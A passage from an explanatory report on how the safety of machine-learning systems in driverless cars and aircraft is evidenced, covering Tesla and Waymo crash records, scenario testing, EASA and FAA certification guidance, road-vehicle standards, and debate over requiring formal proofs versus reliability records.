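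Jha (2026) reported in *Tesla submitted self-produced FSD safety figures* that Tesla gave regulators in Sweden and the Netherlands safety figures it had produced itself. Seven traffic-safety researchers examined Tesla's European research for a Reuters investigation, which Claims Journal republished as *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026). Tesla had compared cars using Full Self-Driving, with its own professional drivers at the wheel, with all the Teslas that ordinary European owners drove manually. The difference in safety could therefore come from the drivers.

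The sample also covered only tens or hundreds of thousands of miles. Even 300,000 miles without an injury would show only that the injury rate is at most 13 times the human rate that RAND used. Tesla instead counted events such as hard braking, rapid acceleration and honking. The researchers considered hard braking a possible indicator of danger, though its link to crash rates isn't well established, and honking a poor one. All seven said the research provided no evidence for Tesla's claim that the system prevents fatal crashes.

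The Dutch regulator, RDW, says it did its own extensive testing on tracks and public roads and didn't rely on Tesla's statistics. But it won't publish how it measured safety or why it judged the system safe. Kirkham and Mannes (2026) report in *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep ‘Full Self-Driving’ Safety Data Secret* that RDW gives Tesla's commercial secrets as the reason, and that Tesla had been pressing it for confidentiality since late 2024. Other countries have relied on RDW's tests, which may have been thorough, but the public can't check whether they were.

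Sweden's transport authority urged the EU to reject Tesla's self-driving software unless Tesla removed its ability to exceed speed limits, according to *Sweden may block EU approval of Tesla's self-driving software* (Vimal, 2026). As with the school buses, the complaint concerns a specific rule, and a single drive can show whether a car breaks it, without crash statistics.

Waymo publishes its mileage by city, the federal report number of each crash and the human crash rates it uses for comparison, so IIHS could test the company's claims and arrive at a different figure. The law also requires Waymo to report crashes, so it can't simply leave out the bad ones. IIHS found 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, but neither company published the mileage needed to turn those counts into rates.

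Even Waymo's record depends partly on trust. No federal rule requires the company to report mileage, so every rate is calculated from its own mileage figure. Operators also write the crash descriptions. Jang found that 18% of reports with an airbag deployment recorded in a data field read like minor incidents because the written description didn't mention the airbag. A record that outsiders could fully check would need to include audited mileage and the software release each car was running, since the software changes often.

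### Scenario tests and simulation

In *scenario-based testing*, engineers list situations such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van, stage each one on a track or in a simulator, and vary details such as speed and distance. This method can cover rare events before release, as a proof can, but like road records it covers only the examples tried.

As with importance sampling, turning the results into a crash rate requires knowing how common each situation is. *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* proposes estimating the rate from 118 test cases of 15 seconds each. Each case gets a weight meant to reflect its importance on real roads, and the weighted failures are used to estimate an accident rate. At an average of 36 km/h, all 118 cases cover about 18 kilometres, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the weights. If the cases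 were a plain random sample, passing all of them would show with 95% confidence only that the car fails in at most 2.5% of such situations.

Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put a simulated Waymo car in the place of one of the drivers. The simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the one who had to respond. This is some of the best evidence available on deaths, but it covers only mistakes that people make, and not faults peculiar to the software.

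Such results also depend on the simulator being accurate, which later road data can help to check. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles with human safety drivers and counts both real collisions and ones Waymo simulated. It lists no collisions in which the car left the road or hit a fixed object, and only one in which it ran into the vehicle ahead. The driverless fleet has since had 2 single-vehicle injury crashes, compared with an expected 72, and Teoh and colleagues found that it rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. The agreement between the two records is encouraging but rough, because the earlier figures mixed real and simulated events.

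Xintao Yan, Henry Liu and colleagues at the University of Michigan made a more direct comparison in 2023. They trained a traffic simulator on recordings from a roundabout in Ann Arbor and ran it long enough for simulated cars to crash. The rate, types and severity of the crashes were similar to those in real crash data. This supports using the simulator to reproduce how human drivers behave at that roundabout, but doesn't show that it would work at other junctions. The simulator also can't test whether a detector would recognise a pedestrian at dusk, because it models vehicle movements and not camera images.

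## What regulators accept as evidence, and whether proof should be required

Regulators have to decide whether to approve a system before it has much of a road or flight record. Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, asks for error bounds as part of the evidence, although it admits that theory often can't supply useful ones.

### EASA's request for error bounds

EASA's 2024 Concept Paper Issue 02 states in Objective LM-04 that an applicant "should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds". The objective is part of *learning assurance*, EASA's term for the activities meant to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model generalises well enough for its task. The paper is guidance, not law, but EASA can apply it to a particular project through a document called a Certification Review Item.

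EASA concedes that bounds for large models are "often too large without an unreasonable amount of training data", but hopes for sharper ones in future. For now, applicants can calculate bounds from test data. These bounds don't depend on the model's complexity, but they require a large test set. In Objective LM-14, EASA then asks applicants to check the bounds they expected against the test results.

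That check can show that a bound is false but not that it is useless, because no test result can contradict a bound that limits the error rate to 100%. A team with enough test data to check a training-data bound closely could use the same data to calculate a tighter bound directly. The training-data bound could still help a team plan how many examples to collect, but for the dent detector in EASA's own study the number was more than a billion.

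EASA doesn't say how tight a bound must be. Applicants set the acceptable levels for most of their own metrics, so a vacuous bound could satisfy the wording of LM-04. Objective LM-09 guards against this by requiring applicants to feed the measured performance back into the safety assessment and explain any difference from the figures they gave under LM-04. That step should reveal an error rate too high for the hazard, whatever bound the applicant gave.

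EASA's guidance on test data is looser than the mathematics requires. It asks for the test set to be independent of the training set, which it explains as having no data points in common. An applicant could meet that wording with thousands of nearly identical frames from a few landings, and would then calculate an error limit that is much too low. EASA is stricter about reusing test data, and warns that a team that changes its model after a poor result may need a new test set.

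In other objectives, EASA asks for test data that cover the whole operational design domain and a performance evaluation that covers every pair of its parameters. If a domain has ten parameters, each divided into five ranges, there are 1,125 pairs of ranges but nearly 10 million full combinations. A team could test every pair without ever testing a low sun, a wet runway and a steep approach together.

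Formal methods have a small role in this scheme. EASA considers them promising for showing robustness but says they appear to be limited to "local evaluations" of small regions around particular inputs. It suggests using them to search for inputs that fool the network. It expects that methods of this kind will probably be necessary, though, to show that a trained network keeps its properties when engineers convert it to run on an aircraft's computer. Showing this is a much narrower task than showing that the network's answers are right, but it still matters because rounding errors can invalidate a proof.

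### From the 2020 report to the 2026 draft

The request for bounds goes back to a joint project between EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss developer of machine-learning avionics. Their March 2020 report examined, among other things, whether developers could provide performance guarantees for neural networks. EASA called the report a first major step towards defining learning assurance. The report introduced a W-shaped development process, which extends the V used in conventional aviation engineering. The V has requirements down one side and the matching checks up the other, and the W adds a second V for the data and the training.

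EASA cites the same report for the point that the bounds are often too large. Daedalean had a commercial interest in showing that regulators could certify learned systems, so its admission is more credible than a competitor's would be. EASA kept the aim anyway. In a 2021 draft quoted by Aviation Today (2021), it described the main challenge as guaranteeing that a model trained on samples performs adequately on "unseen operational data".

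EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 in June and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge. It also covers "advanced automation", where a person may supervise remotely or not at all.

According to Christensen and colleagues, the draft splits LM-04 in two. Objective S-LM-06 concerns generalisation before testing, and SU-LM-14 concerns generalisation after testing and also includes the old LM-14. The prefixes suggest that the first applies only to supervised learning, where every training example comes with the correct answer, while the second also covers unsupervised learning.

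The split clarifies the problem but doesn't solve it. Christensen and colleagues say that theoretical bounds are still too loose to satisfy the first objective for large networks. Their Safety Nets satisfy the second by checking every entry in a table, which isn't possible for a perception system. A developer of a pedestrian or runway detector could therefore realistically meet the second objective, by using a test-set bound, but not the first.

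Other parts of the draft would give more weight to measured performance. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the draft's opening chapters, describes a proposal called "net safety benefit". If a system demonstrably makes operations safer overall, EASA could reduce the rigour it requires by one level, though not where a failure would be catastrophic. Developers could also collect evidence in "shadow operations" before relying on a system. According to the essay, EASA accepts that nobody can exhaustively verify a learned system and aims for bounded and managed uncertainty.

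EASA has started to turn the guidance into formal specifications. Its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base this work on Issue 02, so the request for bounds could become part of the specifications. The first proposal, NPA 2025-07, was published on 10 November 2025 and covers systems that assist or cooperate with people. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that comments had closed in March and that EASA had yet to respond to them. A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to each part of aviation.

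### Avoiding the hardest cases

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who all work for aerospace companies, compare the European and American approaches in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. They report that EASA will at first accept only learned components that don't need design assurance level A or B, the two highest. A component's level determines how rigorously engineers must develop and check it. In general, level A applies where a failure could be catastrophic, B where it could be hazardous, C major and D minor.

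An assurance level isn't a failure rate, but it reflects the same classes of severity as the numerical targets for aircraft. The zero-failure rule shows why the restriction matters:

| Failure condition | Usual level | Target per flight hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | D | 10⁻³ | 3,000 |
| Major | C | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| Hazardous | B | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million |
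| Catastrophic | A | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion |

A hundred aircraft flying day and night would need about four months to show by testing that a system meets the target for a major condition, and 34 years for a hazardous condition. Levels A and B, which EASA excludes, therefore cover roughly the applications for which testing can't provide the evidence.

EASA and the FAA both also want to start with models that don't change after training, which suits test-set bounds.

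### The FAA and the joint standard

The FAA has no equivalent of EASA's list of objectives. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA plans to learn from individual projects, starting with less critical ones. An applicant and the FAA agree on suitable evidence in an *issue paper*, which the FAA uses when existing rules don't fit a new technology.

One early project was a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots. It replaces a slower conventional algorithm, and the pilot makes the decision, so it needed only level D. Collins described the network, the conditions it was designed for, its training data and its test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper that sets out how this evidence could show compliance. Such an agreement settles what counts as evidence, but Collins still has to produce that evidence for each product. Being only one part of a larger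 system did not reduce the requirements the network had to meet. Darren Cofer, who co-wrote the comparison, works for Collins.

In meetings with industry, the FAA has also described the properties of a trained model that it wants applicants to specify and demonstrate. Bezzecchi and colleagues list six:

- *Precision* is how closely the model's output agrees with the data used to build it.
- *Behaviour* covers what the model does both inside and outside its operational design domain.
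- *Expected error* is a statistical measure of its error when it makes predictions.
- *Level of confidence* is a statistical assessment of how good the output is.
- *Sensitivity* is how much the output changes when the input changes.
- *Data completeness* means that the data cover the whole range of valid inputs.

Expected error and level of confidence are close to the ε and 1 − δ of a statistical bound, so the FAA's request is similar to EASA's in LM-04. But the FAA asks about the finished model and doesn't prescribe a theory.

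The FAA similarly objects that ED-324/ARP6983, the main industry standard for learned components, concentrates on how developers build a model and not enough on evaluating the model they deploy. The objection has some force, because a careful team can still produce a poor detector, whereas a test-set bound holds however the team built the network. But the bound requires representative data and correct labels, so a regulator also needs evidence about the development process, which is the main way to show that the data and labels meet those requirements.

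European and American standards bodies have been writing ED-324/ARP6983 together so that companies don't have to certify the same product in two different ways. The first version covers only levels C and D, because the working group couldn't agree on guidance for A and B. Publication was planned for mid-2026 but has been delayed. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) lists the standard as still a draft on 2 October, with a target date of 31 December.

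First approvals have also taken longer than industry expected. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first approvals by the end of 2025, and Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, suggested that they might be for systems that warn pilots of a runway overrun. Embraer's overrun warning system received European certification in July 2026, but conventional software can also calculate such warnings, so the certification isn't evidence that EASA has approved a learned component. EASA's September summary of its work for Asia-Pacific regulators (EASA, 2026) lists guidance, research and rulemaking but no approvals.

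### What road rules ask for

Rules and standards for automated cars rely more on safety cases, and they pay more attention to what happens after approval.

| Rule or standard | Status | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| UN rules for driverless vehicles | Adopted in June 2026 | Safety case, audits, tests and reports from service |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Binding | Audits, tests and reports from service, with an indicative fatality rate |
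| UL 4600 | Voluntary standard | Safety case |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary specification | Process evidence and a safety argument |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | Law, with detailed principles to follow | Comparison with careful and competent drivers |
| US federal rules | Binding | Manufacturers' own certification, then crash reports |

None of these requires formal proof as a general condition of approval. A proof or an error bound can support a claim in a safety case, but the manufacturer usually decides whether to offer one.

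UL 4600 leaves developers particularly free to choose their evidence. It lists many topics that a safety case must address, and an independent assessor checks the argument, but it sets no required crash rate or number of test miles. It also requires *safety performance indicators*, measurements that show whether a claim still holds in service. For example, if a safety case includes the claim that a detector misses at most 1% of pedestrians and road data later show 2%, the developer has to deal with the false claim even if nobody has been hurt. Such monitoring would make an error bound much more useful, because a bound alone can't show that the roads have changed.

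ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, focuses more on the development process. It covers the data, training and checking of AI in road vehicles, and calls for an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. It complements ISO 26262, which deals with faults, and ISO 21448, which deals with systems that work as designed but still can't handle a situation, such as a pedestrian detector that fails at dusk even though no part is broken.

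Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles that aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard may be stricter than a comparison with average drivers, but it is harder to test against road records because nobody has a crash rate for careful drivers alone.

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and regulators don't approve vehicles before they go on sale. In September 2025, NHTSA announced plans for three rule changes for cars without manual controls. The changes cover equipment such as windscreen wipers, lights and gear displays, so they don't require evidence about how well the software drives. A voluntary programme that NHTSA proposed in January 2025 would go further by having independent assessors review companies' safety cases.

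### The case for requiring proof

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues made the best-known case for proof in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They argue that testing can't rule out rare failures in systems where mistakes do great harm, and propose a framework with three parts:

1. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
2. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
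3. A *verifier* produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The proof may also limit the probability of harm instead of excluding it.

Suppose a car drives at 10 metres per second. In the world model, the car detects any pedestrian at least 15 metres ahead, starts to brake within half a second, and slows by at least 6 metres per second squared. The specification requires it to stop before reaching the pedestrian. The car travels at most 5 metres before braking and 8.3 metres while braking, so it stops within 13.3 metres, which proves that it meets the specification. Perception contracts and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety use the same kind of argument for particular driving tasks.

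Such proofs have worked well for conventional software. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, by feeding them randomly generated programs. They found errors in every compiler. But after six years of processor time testing one of them, CompCert, they had found errors only in the parts that its developers hadn't proved correct. Aviation regulators already accept proofs in place of some tests of conventional software under DO-333, a supplement to the software standard, but they don't require them.

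A compiler is unusually well suited to proof because computer scientists can define exactly what a program means, while nobody can define exactly what counts as a pedestrian in a picture.

### Objections to the world model and the specification

The philosopher James Fetzer argued in 1988 that a proof can establish facts about a program as an abstract object, but not about how a physical machine will behave. Andrew Dickson applied a similar argument to the newer proposals in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He objects that the physical world is too complicated to model accurately and that nobody can measure its starting conditions in enough detail.

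In the braking example, if the road is icy and the car can slow by only 2 metres per second squared, it needs 30 metres to stop and hits a pedestrian standing 15 metres away. The proof contains no mistake, but it assumes stronger braking than the icy road allows.

A simple calculation shows how much this can weaken a guarantee. If the probability of harm is at most ε when the world model holds, and the model fails with probability q, then

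P(harm) ≤ ε + q

Suppose a proof shows that the risk is at most one in a billion per hour when its assumptions hold, but they fail in one hour out of 10,000. The guaranteed limit is then about one in 10,000 per hour, and proving a tighter bound would hardly change it. The real risk may be much lower, because most failures of the assumptions do no harm, but that would need evidence too.

Supporters can reply that the world model can be inaccurate as long as it errs on the side of caution. Engineers could assume that every road is icy, or measure the grip and make the car slow down when grip is poor. This works for braking because a single number describes how well a car can brake, and engineers can test that number with conventional methods. This approach may also make a road record easier to interpret, since the record only has to show how often a few listed assumptions fail.

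Perception is much harder. A specification need not define what a pedestrian looks like, since "the car doesn't hit anyone" is clear enough. But the world model then has to describe how people appear to a camera in all weathers, clothes and positions, and nobody can write that description. Dickson wrote mainly about larger dangers than traffic, such as engineered viruses. His objection is weak for braking distances but as strong as he claims for detecting pedestrians.

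AI can make proofs easier to produce. For example, a coding agent helped build the second-place entry in the 2026 verification competition in two months. But making a proof easier to produce doesn't show that its assumptions match real road conditions.

Like proofs, other kinds of evidence depend on assumptions. A test-set bound holds only if the roads resemble the test pictures, and a crash record is a guide to next year's safety only if next year's software behaves like this year's. A proof at least has to state its assumptions, so a regulator can reject a specific one, such as an assumption about braking on ice. This is a good reason to welcome proofs, but it doesn't show that regulators should require them.

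### What a requirement would do

If regulators had required a proof of safe driving that covered perception, none of today's driverless cars could have entered service. Judging by Waymo's record, such a rule would probably have led to several hundred more injury crashes, even allowing for disputes about the human benchmark. Nobody had that record when the first driverless cars went on the road, so it can't show that regulators were right to allow them at the time. It does show that driverless cars can greatly improve safety without such a proof.

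A badly chosen requirement could also make cars worse. If regulators demanded certificates of robustness to small pixel changes, developers would have a reason to prefer networks that are easy to certify, even though these tend to misclassify more unaltered pictures.

A narrower requirement makes more sense. EASA told the Asia-Pacific regulators that an AI tool may not need its own qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. This principle concerns tools that aviation organisations use, but it also helps show where proof could be required in a car. Conventional software can check whether a planned path keeps a safe distance from every detected vehicle. A regulator could reasonably require proof that this checker works and that the car never follows a path the checker rejects. However, no similarly simple program can check whether the detector was right to report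 an empty road.

The US National Academies report takes a position between the two sides. It says that machine-learning researchers mostly try to improve average performance, while safety engineers try to prevent rare, serious failures, and it proposes a research agenda to bring the two together. It describes formal guarantees as valuable, despite the limits it finds in current methods. Developers can already follow its advice to set stricter error limits for scenarios where mistakes do more harm. This requires more data and a list of the scenarios, but not a complete model of the world.

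### Trust based on a record of reliability

Some philosophers argue that people can be justified in trusting a system without a proof or an explanation of how it works. The idea comes from Alvin Goldman's *process reliabilism*, which holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. For example, a person with good eyesight can be justified in believing that a bus is coming without knowing how eyes work.

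Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied this to computer simulations in 2018, and Durán later extended it to medical AI. They name four sources of evidence that a computer process is reliable: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. A formal proof would count as verification and validation, so their view accepts proofs as evidence but denies that trust always requires one.

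Alex John London pointed out in 2019 that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain. He argues that carefully testing a medical system's accuracy can matter more than explaining how it works. The comparison with medicine supports using learned systems in general, but two differences weaken it for vehicles. A car's software may change within weeks, whereas aspirin stays the same molecule. Patients can also benefit from a drug that often fails, but an aircraft's most critical systems must hardly ever fail.

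Earl Conee and Richard Feldman raised a broader difficulty in 1998, known as the *generality problem*. Every process belongs to many types, and each type can have a different reliability. A detector's answer can be counted as the output of "this network", which is right 99% of the time, or of "this network at dusk", which is right half the time. Reliabilism has no rule for which figure should decide whether someone is justified in trusting the answer. Safety engineers' practical reply is to use the narrowest group of cases that matters for the hazard and has enough data. But then a single overall record can't justify trust in every condition, and somebody has to choose the groups.

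Building a safety record also exposes people to risk before the system has been shown to be safe. Suppose a new driverless fleet has covered 10 million miles without a serious crash. By the zero-failure rule, its true rate of serious crashes could still be as high as three per 10 million miles. Unlike people who join a drug trial, pedestrians near a test car haven't agreed to such risks.

Developers can reduce this risk by building part of the record in simulation, or with a safety driver who can take over. California, for example, requires separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and offering a service to the public. But results from testing with a safety driver depend on the driver as well as the software, so the first miles without a safety driver still carry a risk that neither the earlier record nor a proof about the planner can rule out.
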